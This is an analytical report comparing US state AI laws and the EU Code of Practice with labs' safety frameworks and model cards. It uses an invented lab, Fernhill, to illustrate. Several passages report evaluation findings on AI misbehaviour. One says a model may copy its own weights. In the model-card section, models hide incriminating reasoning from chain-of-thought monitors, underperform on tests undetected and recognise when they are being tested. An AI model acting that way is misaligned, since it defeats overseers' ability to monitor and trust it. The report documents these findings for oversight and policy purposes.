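Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary, until they have dealt with the problem. SB 53 has no such rule. The rule is weaker as an external limit because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the company must justify those criteria, and its policy as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice of other providers.

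On some subjects, such as security, the Code specifies nearly everything the policy must say. The company's security plan must protect against a team of roughly ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and no inside access. It must also protect against insiders, which the Code defines to include AI models because a model might copy its own weights elsewhere. The security rules exempt models less capable than one that anybody can already download.

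A company can meet the Code's governance provisions by giving oversight to a board committee, giving day-to-day monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products, naming clear owners for each risk, and having an internal audit function. A sample policy by METR (2025), matched to the Code's measures, has separate headings for resources, risk culture, incident readiness and record keeping. Few of these topics would need their own heading in a policy written only for California.

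Signatories must reassess the policy every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is failing. They must assess whether the policy is adequate for the models they expect to have over the next year and whether they have followed it, and list any departures with the reasons for them. California also requires a yearly review but does not specify what it must cover.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
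|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the policy duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | Voluntary; the legal duties behind it apply since August 2025 |
| Contents | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California | A fixed risk process, with tiers, forecasts, safeguards and responsibilities |
| Rule on acceptable risk | None | None | None | Company sets and justifies criteria, and proceeds only if the model meets them |
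| Review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Every 12 months or sooner, on adequacy and adherence |
| Changes | Publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | As in California | As in California | Send updates to the AI Office within five business days, with a log of changes |
| Readers of the policy | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions; state may ask for a copy | Public, with redactions; auditor sees the full text | AI Office sees the full text; public gets a summary if necessary |

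California is stricter about publication, as the last row shows. Signatories give their complete policy to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of approving it. They publish a summary only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. A company need not publish a summary if all its models are at least as safe as ones that have already been through the process. EU officials therefore see more than Californian officials do, but the public may have to rely on the policy the company published for California.

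### Who signed, and what signing means

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list.

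The chapter matters only for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, so its reach is narrower than the number of names suggests. Mistral AI is probably one of these providers, judging by Epoch AI's compute estimate. It also signed the Seoul commitments but had no safety policy on METR's list. Given the Code's rules on publication, however, it could have a complete policy on file in Brussels that outsiders have never read.

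The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code itself. Meta and other companies that did not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

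Breaking a safety commitment violates the statute in California. In the EU, a company that departs from the Code loses its simplest proof of compliance, but the Commission would still have to show a breach of the AI Act itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies had a year's grace after the duties began, and the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls would start on 2 August 2026. By the end of 2026 the grace period was over, but the Code was still voluntary.

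## How far the labs' safety policies meet the requirements

The leading AI companies have all published safety policies, and the 2026 versions address most of California's ten subjects. The policies differ more in how informative they are than in which subjects they cover. For instance, Meta names the executives who decide whether to release a model, while xAI names nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI now have two documents each, so any comparison has to start with the right one.

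### Which document counts

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company said it would use the new framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and set out what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

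OpenAI did much the same on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as both its "Frontier AI Framework" under California law and the public summary of its safety policy under the EU's Code of Practice. The company still has its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

One reason for having two documents is that the companies' definitions don't match the legal ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An accident that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall far short of Anthropic's. A footnote in the policy leaves the statutory definition to "separate compliance frameworks".

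The split between the voluntary policy and the compliance framework also affects what the state can enforce. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Skipping the check would probably not break the law unless the compliance framework contained the same promise. Companies can therefore try out ambitious commitments without risking a penalty of up to $1 million, but the industry's best-known safety policies may not be the enforceable ones.

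A company's choice of label might not be decisive in court, because the statute defines a framework by its contents and the voluntary policies arguably fit that definition too. The argument is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic, because OpenAI's legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs releases. A court could reasonably treat that appendix as part of the framework. The question has practical consequences. In February 2026, before the new document existed, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments. OpenAI denied the accusation, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

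xAI has put its legal compliance and its general policy into a single text. In the version of 31 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with California's act. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) cites the EU's Code of Practice and does not mention California. SB 53 does not require a company to cite the statute, so the omission is harmless if the contents are there.

### Four companies and ten subjects

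The table below compares the policies of four companies. Meta presented the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's column describes its voluntary policy, so a gap there is not a legal failing. According to Anthropic's announcement, its compliance framework covers the tiers it uses to judge models, its safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents.

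| Subject | Anthropic, voluntary policy, July 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Meta, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Uses a RAND security level as a benchmark | Names NIST and ISO standards | Refers to industry best practices | Names NIST and ISO standards |
| Thresholds | Four, described in words | Three tiers for each of three risks | Three levels, tied to threat scenarios | Mentions tiers without setting them out |
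| Safeguards | Planned measures for each threshold | "Appropriate" measures, none assigned to a tier | Must bring risk down to "moderate or lower" | Training, instructions and filters, "as appropriate" |
| Release decisions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Written justification; more detail in the older policy | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Risk must be "acceptable"; nobody named |
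| Outside assessors | Required for some risk reports | "May" consult experts | Consults experts "where appropriate" | Nothing specific |
| Updates | Board approves; public by the effective date | Yearly review; changes public within 30 days | Review at least yearly | Reviewed "periodically" |
| Security of weights | Promises to keep up existing protections | Detailed controls; no attackers specified | Tighter access for more dangerous models | Main controls and types of attacker |
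| Incidents | No section | Detection, investigation and reporting | Company-wide response program | Sources of warnings; possible shutdown |
| Governance | Named officer, board oversight, channels for staff | Names the responsible legal entities | Named executives, compliance team, board oversight | One paragraph |
| Internal use | Risk reports cover the riskiest internal models | Applies "in some cases" | Regular assessments, with summaries for authorities | Nothing specific |

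OpenAI's and Meta's documents would probably meet California's loosely worded publication requirements, since each addresses the contested subjects at least briefly. xAI's document is more doubtful because it doesn't describe how the company uses outside assessors or manages the risks of using its own models internally, and SB 53 requires both descriptions. xAI could argue that its risk process covers internal use because it applies to a model's whole life, including training. Its case on outside assessors is weaker, since the document mentions "human expert red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but doesn't specify whether those experts work for xAI.

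How informative each lab's policy is varies by subject. xAI says more than OpenAI about which attackers its security should stop, listing sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, insiders, and state-sponsored attackers. OpenAI gives more detail about its controls: encryption, approval by more than one person for access to model weights, detailed logs, and limits on what a running model can send out of its environment. A reader would need both kinds of information to judge whether the weights are safe.

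These texts also age quickly. Anthropic had already issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, before the July one.

### Thresholds without consequences

OpenAI's legal document defines levels of danger precisely but is vague about how the company will respond to them. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, a tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A tier 2 model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A tier 3 model can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat using connected equipment.

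OpenAI's safety policy roughly describes what moves a model from one tier to the next, but it does not assign particular safeguards to any tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

The Preparedness Framework goes further by attaching consequences to two thresholds, High and Critical, which it defines in almost the same words as tiers 2 and 3, according to passages METR quoted in December 2025. A model at High must have robust safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI therefore carried the definitions over into its legal document but left the stricter consequences in the voluntary framework. If only the legal document is binding, California could enforce the general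 promise about acceptable risk but perhaps not the specific rule for a Critical model.

The tiers also leave out some of the risks. OpenAI names harmful manipulation as a category but sets no tiers for it, because it considers its approach "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. That does not matter in California, whose definition of catastrophic risk omits manipulation, but the EU's Code covers it. California's definition does include radiological and nuclear weapons, while the wording of OpenAI's two higher tiers covers only chemical and biological threats. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary nuclear knowledge is classified and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and special equipment. This explanation for setting no threshold is reasonable, and arguably enough to count as describing an approach.

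Meta's framework has a similar gap because it focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic's voluntary weapons thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons, but according to its announcement, the compliance framework covers radiological and nuclear threats too.

Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to each, and tests whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of them. Some scenarios are concrete enough for an outsider to picture the test. In one, a model automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find, and does so much more cheaply or quickly than would be possible without such AI. If releasing a model could substantially contribute to a scenario, Meta rates the model "high" and will release it only after safeguards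 have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

The top rating, "critical", is for models that could contribute to a catastrophe while still in development, or would uniquely enable one in a way Meta cannot prevent. For these models, Meta promises stricter control over access to the weights "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The corresponding promise for "high" models has no such qualification, so as written, the policy is weaker on this point for the more dangerous models. This may be accidental, but it would matter in a dispute over whether Meta had complied.

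Meta also narrows the set of disasters in scope. Each must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve today on the same terms without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. California's definition has no equivalent of the last condition. Suppose a model slowly stole $2 billion on its own in a single incident, and banks could still reverse the transfers. The theft might count as a catastrophe in California and fall outside Meta's framework. (In another respect Meta goes further than the law, because it includes cyberattacks that a person supervises.)

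xAI's thresholds are the hardest to pin down. In deciding whether to accept a risk, xAI reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". The sentence containing that phrase appears word for word in OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, where tables define the tiers. xAI's document has no such tables. Its paragraph on governance is also nearly identical to a passage in OpenAI's. Perhaps one company adapted the other's text, or both worked from the same draft. Either way, the borrowed wording leaves xAI's readers with a reference to tiers that they cannot look up. xAI's December version had promised an outline of "quantitative thresholds", but the June version contains no figures for any of them. Someone who had xAI's complete test results could not use this policy to work out whether a release was allowed.

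Anthropic's voluntary policy is more specific. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace its entire research and research-engineering staff at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold crossed if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if developers normally tripled both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, they would make a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because it need not double the rate of progress.

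Anthropic separates what it plans to do at each threshold from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did.

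The argument has some force, but every company could use it to justify not waiting for the others. Anthropic adds two checks. It promises to admit when a model's risk is high in absolute terms, even if competitors would impose much of that risk anyway. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the risk report if comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead.

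### Who decides and who checks

Anthropic and Meta both name decision-makers, which gives employees, regulators and courts somebody to question when a company departs from its policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the reports must go to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer.

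At Meta, the Chief AI Officer supervises a Director of Alignment and Risk and must give that director enough staff, money and computing power. The structure is clear, but if the Chief AI Officer also leads model development, as the title suggests, it has the conflict of interest that the EU's Code is meant to avoid.

OpenAI assigns responsibility for complying with California's law to a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC. It also mentions a Safety Advisory Group that recommends whether risks are acceptable, but readers have to consult the Preparedness Framework for more on who decides on a release. The legal document gives more detail about changes to the policy. It lists the officials who may propose them, and material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

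Most of the labs' commitments to outside assessment are optional. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" on both the risks and the safeguards. Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate". Anthropic's voluntary policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, though the trust can request a review at any time. The reviewing organization must have no financial stake in Anthropic and must see a nearly complete version of the report. It can publish its criticisms as long as it leaves out confidential details. Anthropic's description of outside review is much more useful than OpenAI's, though Anthropic says the process is an experiment.

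OpenAI's sentence on using outsiders may well be enough for California, but it looks weaker under New York's requirement for detail. If New York officials apply that requirement strictly, OpenAI will have to state when it uses outsiders and what access they get. xAI will have to write this part from scratch.

The labs' commitments on internal use vary similarly. Meta promises to assess regularly whether its own use of its models could cause a catastrophe, and to give authorities a summary "as appropriate". Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behavior or automated research than earlier ones. OpenAI applies the process in its legal document to released models and "in some cases internally", when a model might get around the systems meant to oversee it, but does not specify which cases.

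California also requires developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and Meta does this most fully. Its triggers include a large increase in computing power over the last version that had a report, a model crossing a risk threshold, and new tools or abilities that materially raise the danger. A company could still dispute what counts as "materially", but it could not avoid a report just by keeping a model's old name.

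### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

METR's comparison of twelve policies, last updated in December 2025, also covers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. METR looked for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a process for updates.

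Six companies had all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Amazon had eight, because it gave no conditions for halting development. xAI had six, lacking those conditions, a timetable for testing and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities. That commitment matters because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can make it seem further below a threshold than it is. All twelve policies covered safeguards on released models, accountability and updates.

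METR's list only partly matches California's. METR's includes conditions for halting development or deployment, which SB 53 does not require. California requires policies to cover technical standards, incident response and internal use, which METR did not count separately. A full score from METR therefore does not show that Google DeepMind or Microsoft met the law's requirements. The policies METR reviewed also predate the law's effective date.

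The passages METR quoted differ in style. Microsoft had four levels for help with weapons. At "medium", a model gives someone with a relevant PhD some help with a known threat. At "high", it gives such an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or gives someone with general scientific training meaningful help with a known one. Microsoft kept these levels qualitative, arguing that they are easier to adapt than numerical ones while the science is young. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", based on the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. It had separate sets for misuse, AI research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend), and also covered harmful manipulation.

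Amazon's policy was less complete in two ways. It said the development team would apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crossed a threshold, which repeats the requirement without explaining it. METR also recorded three areas of risk in the policy: weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A policy limited to those three areas would also have to cover models that evade their developer's control to comply with California's law.

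### Low scores for policies that may comply

METR counted elements in the policies of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same companies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

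For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the study gives a score, its reasoning, quotations from the policy, and suggestions for improvement. The criteria fall into four groups. "Risk identification" covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. "Risk analysis and evaluation" covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk. "Risk treatment" covers the safeguards, and "risk governance" covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them.

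The study also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the leading practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
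| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Low marks do not imply a breach of SB 53, since many of the criteria cover things the law does not require. Fernhill, the invented lab, could meet the publication requirement with a policy that has a clear paragraph on each of California's ten subjects. It would still lose marks for lacking internal auditors, an executive whose main job is risk, and a process for finding unfamiliar dangers, none of which SB 53 requires by name. Seven of the twelve real companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

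Fernhill would lose the most marks for failing to state how much risk it accepts. The study assessed whether each company had set a maximum, expressed as a probability and severity of harm, and derived its thresholds from it. These thresholds specify how strong the safeguards must be if a model passes a certain test. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its tolerance for risk. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

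A simplified calculation shows why the starting number matters. Suppose Fernhill expects 20 serious attempts a year to use its model for a biological attack. It estimates that one attempt in 100 would get past its safeguards, and that one in 20 of those would then succeed:

20 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.01 attacks a year

That is one attack a century. If Fernhill had set its limit at one attack in a thousand years, the safeguards would have to be ten times better and stop all but one attempt in 1,000. Without a limit, Fernhill could call the existing safeguards "appropriate" and nobody could show that they fall short. The policy would comply with SB 53 with or without a limit.

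Stelling and colleagues conclude that the policies work better for helping a company manage its own risks than for helping outsiders hold it to account. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do or to establish later that it broke a commitment. The same objection applies to several of the 2026 texts, including OpenAI's passage on outside experts and xAI's on safeguards.

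The scores are now partly out of date because, since the study appeared, Anthropic has rewritten its voluntary policy and Meta, OpenAI and xAI have published new frameworks. Meta would probably score higher now for its named risk director and its loss-of-control scenarios. In the study, Anthropic already had the highest score for a risk executive, at 75 percent. xAI might lose marks because its thresholds are vaguer.

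A July 2026 assessment that used a different method reached a similar conclusion. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies on many aspects of safety besides their written policies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with publishing fuller frameworks, but judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Recurring gaps included the lack of numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

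### Are aviation and nuclear power a fair standard?

SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, on the grounds that the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. An AI company could object that those industries had decades to develop their methods. Airlines can calculate failure rates from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, and each figure in Fernhill's calculation is a guess. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the risk would be ten times higher, and no test of the model would reveal the error. A precise limit based on such guesses could give false confidence.

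Stelling and colleagues accept part of this and write that the low scores "may be natural" in so young a field, but they argue that the lack of experience is a reason to take more precautions in advance. Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes, but the first AI catastrophe might be irreversible or global. Unlike aircraft engines, AI models may also improve suddenly or conceal abilities during tests. Even a rough limit is useful, because outsiders can see when a company relaxes it.

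The study's results help distinguish fair demands from premature ones. The peer ceiling is 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for risk analysis, the lowest of any area, which fits the companies' complaint that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. A company does not need new science to appoint a risk executive, give internal auditors access to its records, or write down who can stop a release. Banks and airlines have done such things for years, and at least one AI company already does most of them. The median governance score of 20 percent is therefore hard to excuse. Comparing AI companies with older industries is reasonable for governance, but harsher for numerical estimates of risk.

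A single percentage should be treated with caution for other reasons too. The study took its benchmark from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the study's authors. Other experts could choose different weights. The study lists as limitations that its scoring involves subjective judgment and that it assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. It also scored public documents, which may not match what companies do. A company may have an internal audit team that its policy doesn't mention, or its staff may do less than the policy promises.

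## What a model card must contain and what the labs' cards contain

A safety policy covers all of a company's models, so a reader who wants to know how dangerous the newest one is needs its model card. California law requires a card to contain only a few things. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards from autumn 2026 contain much more, but an outside expert would still struggle to check some of their conclusions.

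### Seven facts and four summaries

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, whatever the company's revenue. The California Legislature listed seven things it must contain:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
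- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

An ordinary product page could cover all of that. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its safety policy;
- the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to follow the policy for this model.

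The summaries depend on the policy, so a policy with few tests leaves little to summarize. If Fernhill, the invented lab, includes only the virus test in its policy, that is the only test it has to summarize. It can write "none" for the item on outside evaluators. SB 53 does not require a company to disclose test scores, sample questions, how long its testers had, or whether the safeguards were on. It also does not require an overall judgment of the remaining risk, although a summary of the results will usually imply one.

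The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model, with no grace period.

A model card can serve as the transparency report. This rule applies separately to the seven facts and the four summaries, so a developer could apparently put the facts on a product page and the summaries in a long technical card. Legislators also wrote that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practice.

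As with safety policies, a company may remove sensitive material from a model card if it describes and justifies each removal and keeps the full text for five years. If Fernhill blacks out the names of three viruses, it could note that it removed pathogen names to protect public safety.

But a summary always leaves things out. If Fernhill never writes the names of the viruses into its card, it has arguably redacted nothing, so it need not explain the omission or keep the missing details. The rule therefore mostly affects a company that publishes a long document with redactions, and hardly affects one that publishes two bland paragraphs. The separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers an omission only if it creates a false impression, which leaving out a failed test might do but leaving out the virus names would not.

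### The European model report

The EU's Code of Practice has a much longer equivalent, the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory writes for the European AI Office. The signatory must normally give the office access to it by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first.

In the report, the company must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. For each relevant test, it must describe the tasks, how it scored them, how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and how the results compare with those of humans or earlier models. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and more if the office requests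 them. Finally, it must include any reports from outside evaluators or explain why there are none.

Suppose Fernhill found that biology graduates got no further with its model than with a search engine. A sentence saying so may be enough in California, but an official in Brussels could read five of the sessions and notice, for example, that the graduates had asked vague questions and given up after ten minutes. The sentence would then be much weaker evidence of safety, though still true.

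As with safety policies, the public may see only a summary of the report, or nothing at all. A company must update it when the report's justification weakens, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. California requires nothing further for a model that stays on sale unmodified, even if researchers discover a new way to misuse it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026

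OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations doing biomedical or security work can apply to use it.

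All three cards include results from outside tests, several of them run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. Others came from METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Gray Swan (which tests whether attackers can manipulate models).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Critical in cybersecurity | Below the higher biology threshold | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement |
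| Test conditions | Jailbreak tests run without the production safeguards | Expert biology exercise built around 16 hours of work | Tests grouped by the threshold they inform |
| Outside evaluators | AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | METR, AISI | AISI, among others |
| Remaining risk | Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor | Risk from misalignment "low" | In some tests, better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors |

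OpenAI explained its most serious rating in plain terms. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), "Critical" means that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. The company then listed what it did in response, such as encrypting copies of the model and monitoring all its work with tools inside the company. That covers California's last item, on the other steps a developer took to follow its policy. (OpenAI rates its models as High or Critical, the labels in its voluntary policy, and not by the numbered tiers in its legal one.)

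OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that inform the High rating from those for Critical, and puts tests that are only informative in a third group, so a reader can see which results OpenAI used for which decision. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the card, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for openly rating GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released. He was less impressed with Anthropic, which decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's own threshold for automated research, when he thought it had.

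Test conditions can matter as much as scores. OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's own resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) by switching off the filters that protect the public product. Other AI models wrote the attacks, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Otherwise, Astra might have done well just by recognizing the kinds of attack it had seen in training.

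Details like these also let outsiders find faults in a test that they could not find from the score alone. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the previous version, included a task on modeling and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two or three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. Two or three hours of a specialist's time would cost $300 to $750, at $150 to $250 an hour. A determined attacker could easily spend more than $50 on the model, so its score may understate what it can do.

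Both OpenAI cards contain findings that make the company's own tests less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. It also managed to do badly on tests without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, according to the passages Mowshowitz summarized. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may not behave well elsewhere. OpenAI stressed that most of the evidence on evading monitors came from tests in which it told the model to try, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

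None of these statements about remaining risk includes a probability, so "low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Stelling and colleagues found the same weakness in the safety policies.

### Outside testers

The best evidence that outside testing can change a product is a tester's own account, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It tested the same underlying model with several sets of safeguards, including a version with no biological safeguards.

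In one of its tests, SecureBio asks models for help evading screening. With the separate filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, although earlier models had refused under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused, so customers would probably have been protected anyway, but only by the filters and not also by the model's own refusals.

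Under SB 53, OpenAI could have reduced all this to a sentence saying that an outside group tested the model for biological risk. That sentence would have left out the three weeks between first access and release, the versions tested, the problem and its fix. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, fifteen days after the launch.

Outside evidence can also arrive long after people have started using a model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December, nearly three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. AISI had built a realistic company network, with no deliberately planted way in, and disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Both models broke into the network. This result supports OpenAI's Critical rating much more strongly than a company's description of its own tests could.

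Outside testing is also patchy. OpenAI gave AISI separate sections of the GPT-6 Astra card on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model. Anthropic gave outside groups a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers, including those from autonomous behavior, but disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. For those risks, it relied heavily on the judgment of a few human experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. California's phrase about the "extent" of outside involvement seems to call for a breakdown by risk, but a company could also read it as applying to the card as a whole.

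### One biology result, three levels of detail

The November card for Mythos 5.2 has a passage assessing whether the model could help experts create new biological or chemical weapons. A company that wanted only to satisfy SB 53 might have summarized the assessment and its result in two sentences: "Experts used the model on two demanding scenarios. It helped them, but not enough to cross our threshold."

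Anthropic disclosed much more, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

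The first measure is rising quickly. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the teams used all their time, the model let them work about 7.5 times as fast (15 ÷ 2), compared with 4.2 times for Opus 5.5 on the same assumption. Anthropic judged that the model was still below the threshold even at the higher figure. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not explained what figure would have put it above. Readers therefore can't tell how Anthropic got from the evidence to its judgment, or whether 30 working days or a feasibility score of 6 would have changed it.

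Before running the test, Anthropic could have described a combination of results that would have changed its mind, even though it might fairly object that a single cutoff would be falsely precise when the scores depend on the opinions of a few graders.

The 15-day figure is also an estimate. To measure the model's effect, Anthropic would need similar teams to attempt the same scenarios without it. Readers would need the submissions and the marking scheme to check the feasibility scores. Anthropic has good reason not to publish the submissions, because better ones would be more dangerous in public. It could show them to cleared outside reviewers, and signatories of the EU's Code have to give officials samples from their tests.

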